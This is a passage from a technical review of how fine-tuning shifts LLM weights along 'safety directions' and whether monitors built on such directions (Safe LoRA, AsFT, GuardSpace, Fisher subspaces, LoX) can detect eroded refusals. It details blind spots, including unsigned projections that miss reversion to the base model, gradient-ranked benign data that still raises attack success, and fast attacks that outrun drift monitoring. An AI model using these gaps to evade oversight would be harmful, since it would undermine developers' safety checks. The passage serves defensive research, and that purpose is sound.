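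### Displacements of deliberately trained copies

Instead of relying on released models, one can train a copy of the model to be safe or harmful and record where its weights go. Wang and colleagues define

V_safety = θ_aligned − θ₀ and V_danger = θ_harmful − θ₀

θ_aligned came from training on 10,000 pairs of answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely than the other. θ_harmful came from training on unsafe answers from either Aegis or BeaverTails, two public safety datasets, which gave two danger directions, one for each dataset.

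This requires suitable data and at least one extra training run per direction, but it gives a direction whose sign one can test. Wang and colleagues set the weights to θ₀ + αV and found that, as α increased, the model became steadily less safe along V_danger and steadily safer along V_safety. Moving along these directions therefore affects safety, but it may also affect other behavior, since a copy trained on BeaverTails also learns the length, tone and subjects of that dataset's answers.

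Both defenses based on D have variants that use a harmful copy. Hsu and colleagues replaced the base model in D with a chat model that had lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning, and the results barely changed. This may mean that the two differences share a safety component, or only that the shortcut erases most updates regardless of what D contains. For cases where no base model is available, Yang and colleagues used harmful data to find a harmful direction and kept the updates perpendicular to it. The harmful score averaged 9.0%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% for the version with D, so a direction derived from one harmful dataset misses much of the damage.

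### Gradients on a few safety examples

A gradient gives a direction without any training. Computing the reference direction used by He and colleagues, g_harm − g_safe, takes one forward and one backward pass per answer, and storing it takes as much memory as a copy of the weights. The direction's sign is meaningful, because moving the weights against g_harm makes the harmful answers more likely and the opposite move makes them less likely.

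There is a simple connection between gradients and trained copies. Let θ′ be the weights after one step of gradient descent on a single example z with learning rate η. Then, as Wang and colleagues derive,

⟨θ′ − θ₀, θ_harmful − θ₀⟩ ≈ η[L(z, θ₀) − L(z, θ_harmful)]

The left side measures how far training on z moves the weights toward the harmful copy. The right side is the learning rate times the amount by which the harmful copy has a lower loss on z than the original. An example therefore pushes the weights toward the harmful copy if that copy assigns its answer a higher probability than the original does. One can check this by running both models on the example, without computing a gradient. This is a first-order approximation, so it gets less accurate the further apart the two models are.

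A small projection onto a harmful gradient doesn't guarantee that an example is safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ranked Alpaca examples by the cosine between their gradients and a reference gradient from harmful data. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two versions of it with extra safety training, on the 100 examples with the lowest cosines. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 6.2% for the original model and 0% for the other two. Fine-tuning raised it to between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for 100 random examples. The ranking left out the gradient of refusals, which He and colleagues had found necessary. Even so, the results are a warning for any monitor that scores single gradients at the start of training, because a gradient's direction is only valid near the weights where it was computed.

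### Leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix F uses the same kind of gradients, but it is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over N safety examples, where gᵢ is the gradient for the i-th safe answer. Guo and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and Springer and colleagues used 100 safe responses from BeaverTails. Both groups handled each weight matrix separately. Springer and colleagues also used a random projection to reduce each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and they applied the same projection to the weight changes they scored.

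Guo and colleagues define the safety subspace as the span of the d leading eigenvectors of F, where d is the smallest number of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues add up to at least a chosen share of the total. A small drift Δθ then lowers their measure of safety by at least about ½λ_d‖PΔθ‖², where P projects onto this subspace and λ_d is the smallest of the d eigenvalues.

A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights the model has, so a sharp drop in the spectrum partly reflects the sample size. To control for this, Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27.1% for science answers. But refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, which could align their gradients even if the weights didn't represent safety in any special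 way.

The Fisher matrix has no sign, because gᵢgᵢᵀ stays the same when gᵢ changes sign. Averaging the gradients themselves would have preserved it.

### Directions from activations

Another approach starts from activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. GuardSpace, the method Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, runs the safety-trained model on harmful prompts and records the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X, one column per token. It then computes K = XXᵀ, which describes how strongly harmful prompts activate each input direction. This requires forward passes through the safety-trained model but no gradients, base model or harmful answers.

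The method uses K in two ways. One is to decompose the layer's weights W after weighting them by K:

WK = UΣVᵀ

The weighting emphasizes the input directions that harmful prompts use most, so the components with the largest singular values account for most of what the layer does with such prompts. Zhang and colleagues freeze these components. They multiply the 128 components with the smallest singular values by K⁻¹ to undo the weighting, then build the LoRA adapters from them.

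The other use is to block updates that would change the layer's response to harmful prompts. The eigenvectors of K with eigenvalue zero span its null space, which contains the input directions in which the recorded prompts have no component. If P is the projection onto this space, then PX = 0. The layer applies W′ + BAP to its input, where W′ is W minus the starting value of BAP, so training starts from the original weights. Since BAPX = 0 for any A and B, fine-tuning can't change the layer's response to the recorded prompts.

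For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts use only the first, as in X = (3, 0)ᵀ. Then P = diag(0, 1). If training produces an adapter BA with rows (5, 2) and (1, 3), then BAP has rows (0, 2) and (0, 3), so its output for X is zero. Fine-tuning can still change how the layer responds to the second input.

The guarantee is probably only approximate in practice. Zhang and colleagues used 520 prompts to construct P. At eight tokens each, these would give more columns than the 4,096 inputs of most layers in Llama-2-7B. K would then usually have no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the method presumably treats very small ones as zero. The guarantee also covers only the recorded prompts, and unfamiliar requests are safe only to the extent that they use the same input directions.

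The results are still the best of the three defenses. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks, again with 10% harmful examples in the main setting:

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 40.5% | 67.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 17.6% | 64.7% |
| AsFT | 8.1% | 67.9% |
| GuardSpace | 2.4% | 69.8% |

On GSM8K, the harmful score was 3.6% with the full method, 5.2% without the special starting values and 52.0% without the projection. The null-space projection therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the starting values obtained by decomposing WK for very little. About 200 to 300 prompts were enough, but with 120 the harmful score was 24.8%. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a related method, which keeps the features that an adapter adds perpendicular to the original safety features.

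These directions come from activations, but they can also be used to score weight changes. The quantity ‖ΔWX‖², which equals the trace of ΔWKΔWᵀ, measures how much an update changes a layer's outputs for harmful prompts. Like the Fisher score, it is the same for ΔW and −ΔW.

The table summarizes what each construction would require of a monitor.

| Reference direction | Formula | Access and data | Main cost | Sign |
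|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned minus base | W_aligned − W_base | Both sets of weights, no data | One subtraction | Yes, but lost in the projection C |
| Trained copy | θ_harmful − θ₀ or θ_aligned − θ₀ | Weights, harmful or preference data | One training run per direction | Yes |
| Gradient | g_harm − g_safe | Weights, a few answers and refusals | One backward pass per answer | Yes |
| Fisher eigenvectors | Top eigenvectors of (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ | Weights, about 100 safe answers | One backward pass per answer, one decomposition per matrix | No |
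| Activations | Eigenvectors of XXᵀ | Weights, 200–500 harmful prompts | One forward pass per prompt, one decomposition per layer | No |

### When movement along a safety direction is dangerous

Safe LoRA and AsFT treat updates along D as safe and updates that leave it as dangerous, so a monitor based on them would raise the alarm when the energy ratio is low. A monitor based on the Fisher or null-space methods would instead raise the alarm when the ratio is high, because in those methods the dangerous updates are the ones inside the safety subspace.

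Part of the disagreement comes from how the papers define damage. Guo and colleagues measure how far the model's output probabilities on harmful prompts have moved from those of the aligned model. By this measure, a model that has become stricter is as damaged as one that has become laxer by the same amount. Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model is optimal, so they also count a change in either direction as damage. D distinguishes the two directions because it points from a model without safety training to one with it.

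Both views can also be right if they concern different directions. Refusals may be fairly insensitive to movement along D and most sensitive to movement along the leading Fisher eigenvectors, which may lie mostly perpendicular to D. Yang and colleagues found that long moves along D were harmless, which fits this explanation. Measuring the angles between D and the leading eigenvectors in the same model would test it.

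The effect of a step also depends on its length. A step of length α along a Fisher eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has an effect of about ½λα². With an eigenvalue of 100, a step of 0.1 has an effect of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. With an eigenvalue of 1, a step five times as long has an effect of only 0.125. This formula holds only for small steps. It gives the same value for steps in opposite directions, which can't remain true over the whole length of D. Subtracting all of D from the chat model gives back the base model, which has no safety training, while adding D again would move the weights further in the direction that safety training took.

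This is where the missing sign causes trouble. Suppose a model has two weights, which are (0, 0) in the base model and (3, 4) after safety training. Then D = (3, 4), with length 5. Two fine-tuning runs start from the aligned model:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | (2, 1) | (−0.4, −2.2) |
| Squared length of drift | 5 | 5 |
| Signed projection onto D | +2 | −2 |
| Energy ratio | 80% | 80% |
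| Final weights | (5, 5) | (2.6, 1.8) |

Run A moved the weights further in the direction of safety training, by 40% of the length of D. Run B moved them 40% of the way back toward the base model. Both runs have the same energy ratio, so an alarm for high ratios would flag both and an alarm for low ratios would flag neither.

When C is the projection onto D, neither Safe LoRA nor AsFT can distinguish drift along D from drift in the opposite direction. The cosine in Safe LoRA is 0.89 for both runs, above the threshold of 0.35, and the penalty in AsFT is also the same for both. A drift of (−3, −4) would fully restore the base model, yet its cosine would be 1 and its penalty zero. If benign fine-tuning moves a model back toward its pretrained state, as in the rebound account, a monitor built on either rule could miss the drift it was meant to detect.

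The signed projection separates the two runs. In a subspace with several directions, a monitor would need a sign for each direction, which it could get from a steering test like that of Wang and colleagues or from the gradient of refusals. A positive projection onto D still wouldn't prove that run A had become safer, because D also reflects instruction training, and the model may only have become better at following instructions.

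## Does safety have weight directions of its own?

The difference D between aligned and base weights reflects safety training along with everything else a developer teaches a model after pretraining. A monitor would work better if safety had weight directions of its own. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they test for different things. A direction is sensitive if a small movement along it changes refusals a lot. It is specific if it affects refusals and little else, so that ordinary learning need not move the weights along it. Deleting or strengthening a few directions can show that they are sensitive, but showing that they are specific requires a comparison with useful learning, which many papers leave out.

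### Deleting and strengthening a few directions

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues (2024) argued early on that safety occupies a small part of the weights. They searched for individual weights that were critical for safety, and used SVD on the model's activations to find critical low-rank parts of the weight matrices. Deleting these parts broke the model's safety without making it less useful, according to *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). But Ponkshe and colleagues point out that freezing the critical weights during fine-tuning did not keep the model safe. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken refusals through other weights too, so a monitor that watched only the critical ones would miss some of the damage.

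Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied what safety training adds to the weights. They mostly used small transformers trained on an artificial language, in which each input combines a task with an object. Whether an input is dangerous depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with a bicycle and dangerous with a bomb. Safety training taught the model to answer dangerous combinations with a single "null" token.

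Let ΔW = UΣVᵀ be the change that safety training made to one weight matrix, and let a be the activation vector that enters it. The quantity σᵢvᵢᵀa measures how strongly a triggers the i-th direction of the change. It was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones, mainly along a few leading directions, so the change had little effect on safe inputs. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly used.

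Jain and colleagues also set the matrix to W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 drew the activations of safe and unsafe inputs further apart. Raising it above 1 made the weakest of their safety training methods more resistant to jailbreaks (requests phrased to get around refusals) while preserving performance on safe inputs. They repeated parts of the analysis on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with similar results. This is good evidence that the change is specific to certain inputs, but it doesn't show that later training on math would avoid the same weights.

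Perin and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning weakens the leading directions of safety training. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K. Let P project onto the k leading output directions of the safety update ΔW_align, and let ΔW_ft be the later fine-tuning update. Their two measures are

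R_align = ‖PΔW_align‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖P(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

R_ft and R_align are each the square root of an energy ratio. R_ft/R_align was below 1 in every case, and for small k it was lower in the models that lost more safety. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 33% for the model with the least safety data and 15% for the model with the most.

However, R_ft can fall without any reversal of safety training. Suppose half the energy of ΔW_align lies in the subspace, and fine-tuning adds an unrelated update of the same length with 1% of its energy there. The subspace then holds (0.50 + 0.01)/2 = 25.5% of the combined energy, so R_ft/R_align is about 0.71, even though the part that safety training added is intact. More safety data probably made ΔW_align longer, which would make R_ft fall less. The correlation could therefore reflect the relative lengths of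 the two updates. A random subspace as a control would have helped to rule this out.

The extrapolation test is more convincing because it changes the weights and measures the effect. LoX strengthens the leading directions before anyone fine-tunes the model:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + αPΔW_align

Perin and colleagues used α = 1.25 and k = 6. They chose six because adding only the six leading directions of each matrix's safety update to the base model gave nearly the same ASR as adding the whole update. They compared LoX with mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data:

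| Fine-tuning data | ASR, no defense | ASR, LoX | ASR, safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Identity-shifting | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

The first figure differs from the 15% above, so gaps of a few points probably mean little. LoX lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.6 points. Six directions per matrix therefore had a large effect on refusals, but HH-RLHF also trains helpfulness, and the same directions may carry much of that training too.

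### Gradients of refusals

Another way to look for safety directions is to compare the gradients of refusals with those of useful tasks. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety gradients occupy a low-rank subspace, while gradients for useful tasks spread over many more dimensions. It also reports that the two often point in conflicting directions, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction.

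Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the parts of each training gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. With a single safety gradient g_safe, such a correction works as follows. If ⟨g_user, g_safe⟩ is negative, a step on the user's data makes refusals less likely, so the method replaces g_user with

g_user − (⟨g_user, g_safe⟩ / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

For g_user = (3, −1) and g_safe = (0, 2), the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). If the inner product is positive, g_user is unchanged. Unlike the projections in Safe LoRA and AsFT, this rule depends on the sign of the inner product. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that SPF preserved nearly all of the original safety without hurting task performance, even in adversarial fine-tuning.

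In *Safety at One Shot*, an overlapping group (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on models whose safety had been damaged by fine-tuning. They trained each model for ten epochs on a single example, a refusal of a request to bypass security checks. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 95.5%, and training on the refusal reduced it to 0%. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the ASR rose from 12.1% to 98.8% and then fell to 10.0%. When the earlier fine-tuning was on a database task, the repair left task scores almost unchanged.

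How far the attack success rate fell depended on the refusal used. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, where harmful training had raised the rate to 95.2%, two general refusals reduced it to 0%. A refusal about malware reduced it to 16.4%, and one about tailored financial advice to 15.2%. Different refusals apparently push the weights in similar but not identical directions.

Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the repair to the low rank of the safety gradient. In four models, the gradient's 20 leading singular directions held 86% to 95% of its energy. But the gradient of a weight matrix on one example is a sum with one rank-one term per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. A gradient from one short exchange would be low-rank whatever its subject. The 100 leading directions held only 95% to 98% of the energy, which suggests that the measured gradients came from more than one short exchange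 or contained rounding noise. The table includes no gradients from useful tasks for comparison.

They also found that the directions of a single refusal's gradient overlap by 0.75 to 0.94 with those of the average gradient over many refusals. This is hard to interpret without the ranks of the two subspaces. If the average gradient spanned 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions, even a random subspace would overlap with it by 0.73.

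The evidence of conflict needs a baseline too. In *NeuronGuard* (2026), a defense that also corrects conflicting gradients, the inner product between the user's gradient and the safety gradient was negative in a large fraction of steps. Two unrelated gradients would have a negative inner product about half the time, so the result is evidence of conflict only if the inner product was negative more often than that, or strongly negative.

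*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method for keeping safety training from damaging other abilities. The method estimates a low-rank subspace from gradients on general tasks, then removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in this subspace. This would be unnecessary if safety and general tasks never shared weight directions. A monitor could likewise remove the part of its reference direction that lies in the general-task subspace.

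### Adding safety back without losing other abilities

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of specificity, that the safety subspace is isolated from the model's general abilities. They fine-tune an aligned model on 500 harmful answers and reverse the sign of the weight change to get a "safety vector" δ_safe. Harmful training also damages other abilities, so this vector contains unwanted parts.

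To separate them, Zhou and colleagues run the aligned model on 128 harmful requests with refusals and apply SVD to each layer's outputs. The leading output directions give a projection P, and the repaired weights are

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + αPδ_safe

A rule based on the entropy of the singular values sets how many directions to keep in each layer. The subspace comes from activations, but the vector they project onto it comes from weight changes.

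After fine-tuning on news classification, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The repair raised the refusal rate to 100% and lowered classification accuracy only from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds the safety vector without projecting it, gave a refusal rate of 51% and an accuracy of 69%. On a harder classification task, accuracy was 64% with the repair and 25% with RESTA.

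A second experiment tested general abilities directly. Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, then added only the projected part of the weight change to the original model:

| Model | Refusal on AdvBench | Reasoning (BBH) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| Full safety update | 98% | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Projected part only | 98% | 68.5 | 81.9 |

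The projection kept the gain in refusals and removed the damage. But Zhou and colleagues didn't compare it with a projection onto a random subspace with the same number of directions, or with a scaled-down version of the full update. Either might also have raised refusals without ruining the model. The experiment also shows only that one particular movement within the subspace leaves general abilities intact. A monitor depends on the converse, that learning a useful skill doesn't move the weights within the subspace, which they didn't measure.

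### Useful and harmful updates compared

Ponkshe and colleagues compared safety with useful learning in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5. For each matrix, their main candidate for a safety subspace was the span of the k leading output directions of D. They built another candidate the same way from base models they had fine-tuned on safe answers from BeaverTails.

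They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math problems to get a useful update, and on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails to get a harmful one. They then projected each update onto the candidate subspace, added each projected update to the aligned weights and tested the resulting model. If the subspace were specific to safety, projection should have preserved much of the harmful update's effect and little of the useful one's.

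Two controls test whether the choice of directions matters. "Random" uses the singular vectors of a random matrix. "Random-K" uses k randomly chosen singular vectors of D instead of the leading ones. All three projections retained about the same energy, so differences in the model's behavior must come from the directions, not the size of the remaining update.

The energy ratios showed nothing unusual. They rose in proportion to k for both kinds of update, just as they did in random subspaces. The behavior differed, however. These are the results with a quarter of the directions:

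| Model | Math accuracy, before → after | Leading quarter | Random-K quarter | Harmfulness (1–5), before → after | Leading quarter | Random-K quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
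| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

(Math accuracy is for the useful update and harmfulness for the harmful one.)

The leading directions made harmful updates more harmful than random directions did in every model, and usually made useful updates more useful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is being trained to do. This counts against Safe LoRA, which treats the part of an update that lies along D as safe.

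But the table is consistent with a weak preference for harm over math. In Llama-2-7B, the leading quarter produced 36% of the full increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for Random-K. For math, the figures were 40% and 30%. By this measure, the advantage over Random-K was larger for harm than for math in every model except Llama-3.2-1B, or four of the five. The math gains are small and rounded to whole points, so this may be noise. Still, Ponkshe and colleagues' "equally" is stronger than these numbers justify.

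Ponkshe and colleagues next tried to remove harm from a mixed update. They fine-tuned on data that was 80% math and 20% harmful answers, which raised the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B from 1.74 to 3.08, then deleted the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. As they deleted more directions, harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Deleting the leading directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to deleting random ones but hurt math more, so choosing the leading directions gave no advantage. Deleting directions from one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-1.5B didn't separate the two effects either.

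A loss of general ability doesn't explain these results. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by no more than about a point across the projections. The models also kept answering nearly all harmless requests.

### Which updates share directions

D might be the wrong place to look, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the updates with each other. For each update, they took the fewest leading output directions that together held a given share of its energy. They measured overlap as Liu and colleagues did for LoRA, but when the two sets had different numbers of directions, k₁ and k₂, they divided by the smaller number. The overlap expected by chance is max(k₁, k₂)/d, where d is the number of output dimensions.

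All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most with each other. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the safety update, D, because it weakens the safety that D adds. In the models trained only on safe answers, the useful update overlapped most with the safety update. The pattern also held when Ponkshe and colleagues safety-trained Llama-3.2-1B with DPO.

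Shared training conditions may account for some of this. The useful and harmful runs started from the same weights and used the same optimizer settings, while D came from the developer's much longer training. This explanation works less well for the models trained on safe answers, because Ponkshe and colleagues did all of that training themselves. But those models were hardly safe. Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness grade of 3.54 after this training, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version, so the safety update in that comparison may encode little safety behavior.

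The overlap also ignores sign, so a useful and a harmful update could share a subspace while pushing refusals in opposite ways.

A larger gap is that Ponkshe and colleagues report math accuracy for the useful updates, but not whether those updates weakened refusals. Other groups have found that benign fine-tuning, including on math, can weaken refusals. If the useful updates did so too, some of their overlap with the harmful updates could reflect lost safety behavior.

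### Activations and convergent misalignment

In their last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues studied activations rather than weights. They recorded activations for 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of math problems and two of harmful or toxic prompts, and measured how much the main directions of each pair of datasets overlapped. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the math problems, so the experiment provided no evidence of a separate region for harmful prompts.

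Their measure could easily miss one, though. Two sets of activations can share 999 of 1,000 directions, for an overlap of 0.999, and still differ consistently enough along the remaining one for a linear classifier to separate them perfectly. Jain and colleagues measured distances to the average activations for safe and unsafe inputs, and did find separate clusters for the two groups in the deeper layers of Llama models.

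Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) also compared averages in an Alignment Forum post on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. After fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice, they subtracted its average activation on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones. This gave one direction per layer in the residual stream, the running sum of activations that passes from layer to layer.

Adding such a direction to the ordinary chat model made up to 50% of its responses misaligned. In a model with nine rank-1 LoRA adapters, removing a single direction from the activations reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 1%. Removing the same direction also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model fine-tuned on extreme sports advice with 336 rank-32 adapters. The two fine-tuning runs had therefore converged on a similar activation direction.

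The weights did not show the same convergence. In a model with one rank-1 adapter, the update to the adapted matrix is baᵀ for two vectors a and b, so b is the only direction the adapter can add to the residual stream. Training this adapter alone caused emergent misalignment, but the cosine between b and the average-difference direction at the same layer was 0.04. The two directions were barely related, given that random vectors of about 5,000 numbers typically have a cosine of 0.014 in magnitude.

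The vector b and the average-difference direction did have related effects. Removing the direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, compared with 76% when Soligo and colleagues removed it from the activations at that layer. The changes the two vectors caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.42. Weight changes that start in different directions can therefore lead to similar behavior. A monitor that compared b with a fixed direction might have missed this run, while one that measured activations in later layers would have had a better chance of catching it.

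Ponkshe and colleagues accept that editing activations can control refusals in a given model, but they object to inferring from this that safety has a stable subspace of its own. The transfer between runs is some evidence of stability, though both runs started from the same chat model. It doesn't show that the direction is specific to safety, which would require showing that the weights move little along it when a model learns something harmless.

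### Do the two sides conflict?

Safety mostly doesn't have weight directions of its own. Suppose moving one unit along a direction changes both refusals and math accuracy by 10 points. Deleting the direction would severely damage refusals and strengthening it would protect them, as in the experiments on sensitivity. Projecting useful and harmful updates onto it would amplify both, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. The same reasoning applies to the Fisher matrix, whose leading directions are by definition the sensitive ones. Springer and colleagues calculate that a random update would barely affect such a small subspace, but updates from real training are not random.

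Researchers disagree about whether any subspace separates safety from general ability. Wei et al. and Zhou et al. report finding one, while Ponkshe et al. say that safety and general learning are entangled. But they tested different subspaces. The first two groups chose directions from the model's activations, and Ponkshe et al. used the leading directions of weight changes.

The projection that Ponkshe and colleagues used also looks only at a matrix's outputs, whereas the specificity that Jain and colleagues found lies in its inputs. Consider a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, and two updates to it:

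| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Safety update | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Math update | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The safety update responds only to the first input and the math update only to the second, but both change only the first output. Projecting the math update onto the safety update's output direction gives an energy ratio of 100%, so an output projection cannot separate the two updates, even though their cosine is zero when they are flattened into vectors. It is still unknown whether real safety and math updates differ in this way, and repeating the experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues with input directions would help to answer that question.

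### What this means for a detector

The experiments that change weights along a few directions suggest what a detector could measure. A run that moves the weights far enough against a direction that strengthens refusals will probably weaken refusals. A detector based on such directions can catch this erosion, but the failure of freezing critical weights shows that it can't be relied on to catch erosion caused by other weight changes.

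How the detector measures movement also matters. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates had no more energy in the leading directions of D than in random ones. A detector that used the energy ratio with these subspaces would have missed these updates, even though harmfulness nearly doubled in Llama-2-7B. A signed projection, or a measure that weights each direction by its effect on refusals, might still detect them.

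Such a measure would still raise false alarms if ordinary learning uses the same directions. Suppose customers fine-tune a model 1,000 times and weaken its refusals in 100 of those runs. A detector that flags 90 of those 100 runs and 40% of the other 900 raises 450 alarms, of which only 20% are correct. Reference directions that strongly affect everything the model does would produce this sort of result.

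Later work on gradients bears on the objection but doesn't settle it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues come closest to an answer. They report that useful gradients spread over a much larger space than safety gradients do, but the larger space could contain the smaller one, so this alone doesn't show that useful training avoids the safety directions. They also report that the two kinds of gradient often conflict, which would mean that useful training regularly moves the weights along those directions. *LSSF*, in which Zhou and colleagues claim that safety is isolated, appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, before Ponkshe and colleagues presented their work at ICLR in 2026, so the claim doesn't appear to be a rebuttal, even though it carries a 2026 date.

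Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces and openly available models. Those models had at most about 7 billion weights, and math was the only useful task in the weight experiments. The results are a strong argument against using the leading output directions of D as a safety detector. They have much less bearing on directions built from the gradients of refusals, or on a reference direction without the part that ordinary tasks share. To test either as a detector, researchers would need many benign runs, some that weakened refusals and some that didn't, with similar amounts of learning in both groups.

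## What happens to the parameters step by step

Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning can show that they moved in a dangerous direction, but not whether a monitor could have detected this in time. Finding that out requires tracking the weights and the model's behavior together during training. Wang and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of this kind for weight directions.

### Drift toward harmful copies of the model

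They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, which makes six runs. Each run used LoRA with rank 8 for ten epochs in batches of eight, or about 6,250 steps. The learning rate was low (5 × 10⁻⁶), to get smooth paths. As training went on, they projected the cumulative drift Δθₜ onto the danger and safety directions V described earlier, which point toward deliberately trained copies of the model:

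p(t) = ⟨Δθₜ, V̂⟩, where V̂ = V/‖V‖

Each danger direction came from 3,000 unsafe answers in either Aegis or BeaverTails. The safety score measures behavior as the average rating that a reward model gives to responses to harmful questions, so higher scores mean safer responses.

In all six runs, the projections onto both danger directions rose throughout training while the safety score fell. Training on larger datasets moved the weights further. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B had a projection of about 8 on the BeaverTails direction and a safety score of 3.8. After training on 50,000 examples, the projection was about 12 and the safety score was −0.3.

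The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero or slightly below it. If benign fine-tuning simply undid safety training, as the rebound account suggests, the projection should have become clearly negative. But the safety direction came from extra training of already safe models, and the developers' original safety training may have moved the weights along a different path.

The contrast between the projections may also come from the training methods. Both danger directions came from supervised fine-tuning with the same LoRA rank, learning rate and batch size as the benign runs, while the safety direction came from DPO. Any two supervised runs from the same starting point may share some drift, for instance toward the style of short written answers. If they also start from the same random A matrix, their early updates share input directions regardless of the data. Training another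 copy in the same way on safe answers would test this explanation. If the benign runs drifted toward that copy too, the rise along the danger directions would be weak evidence of danger.

### Behavior changes later than the weights

When Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its weights changed well before its behavior did. The danger projection first climbed quickly from 0 to 6.0, while the safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model tolerates moderate drift and degrades quickly once its weights leave a safe region.

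These scores are easier to interpret as attack success rates (ASR). In the paper's other experiments with Qwen3-8B, Dolly and the same harmful questions, models with scores of about 3.7 had an ASR of 3% to 5%, and models with scores between 0.5 and 1.4 had an ASR of 10% to 21%. The first phase therefore probably left refusals almost intact. The later collapse was serious, but the model presumably still refused most harmful requests.

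A monitor could use this lag. Stopping the run at a projection of 6.0 would have kept a model with a score of 4.0, when behavioral tests would have shown only a small change. Five of the six runs had two phases like these. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, lost safety at a more even rate, so watching the drift would have given less warning.

The warning time also depends on the learning rate, because the length of a step is roughly proportional to the rate with an Adam-type optimizer. Wang and colleagues used a rate ten times higher in their later experiments, so the weights could cover the same distance in about a tenth of the steps. The five-step attack by Qi and colleagues would leave almost no time to react.

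Part of the lag may come from generating all responses with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If the probability of starting with a refusal falls from 99% to 60%, greedy decoding still produces a refusal every time. Measuring the probability of refusal on a few harmful prompts might therefore give an equally early warning without a reference direction. The Fisher formula also predicts some lag. In it, damage grows with the square of the drift, so at half the final drift only a quarter of the damage has occurred.

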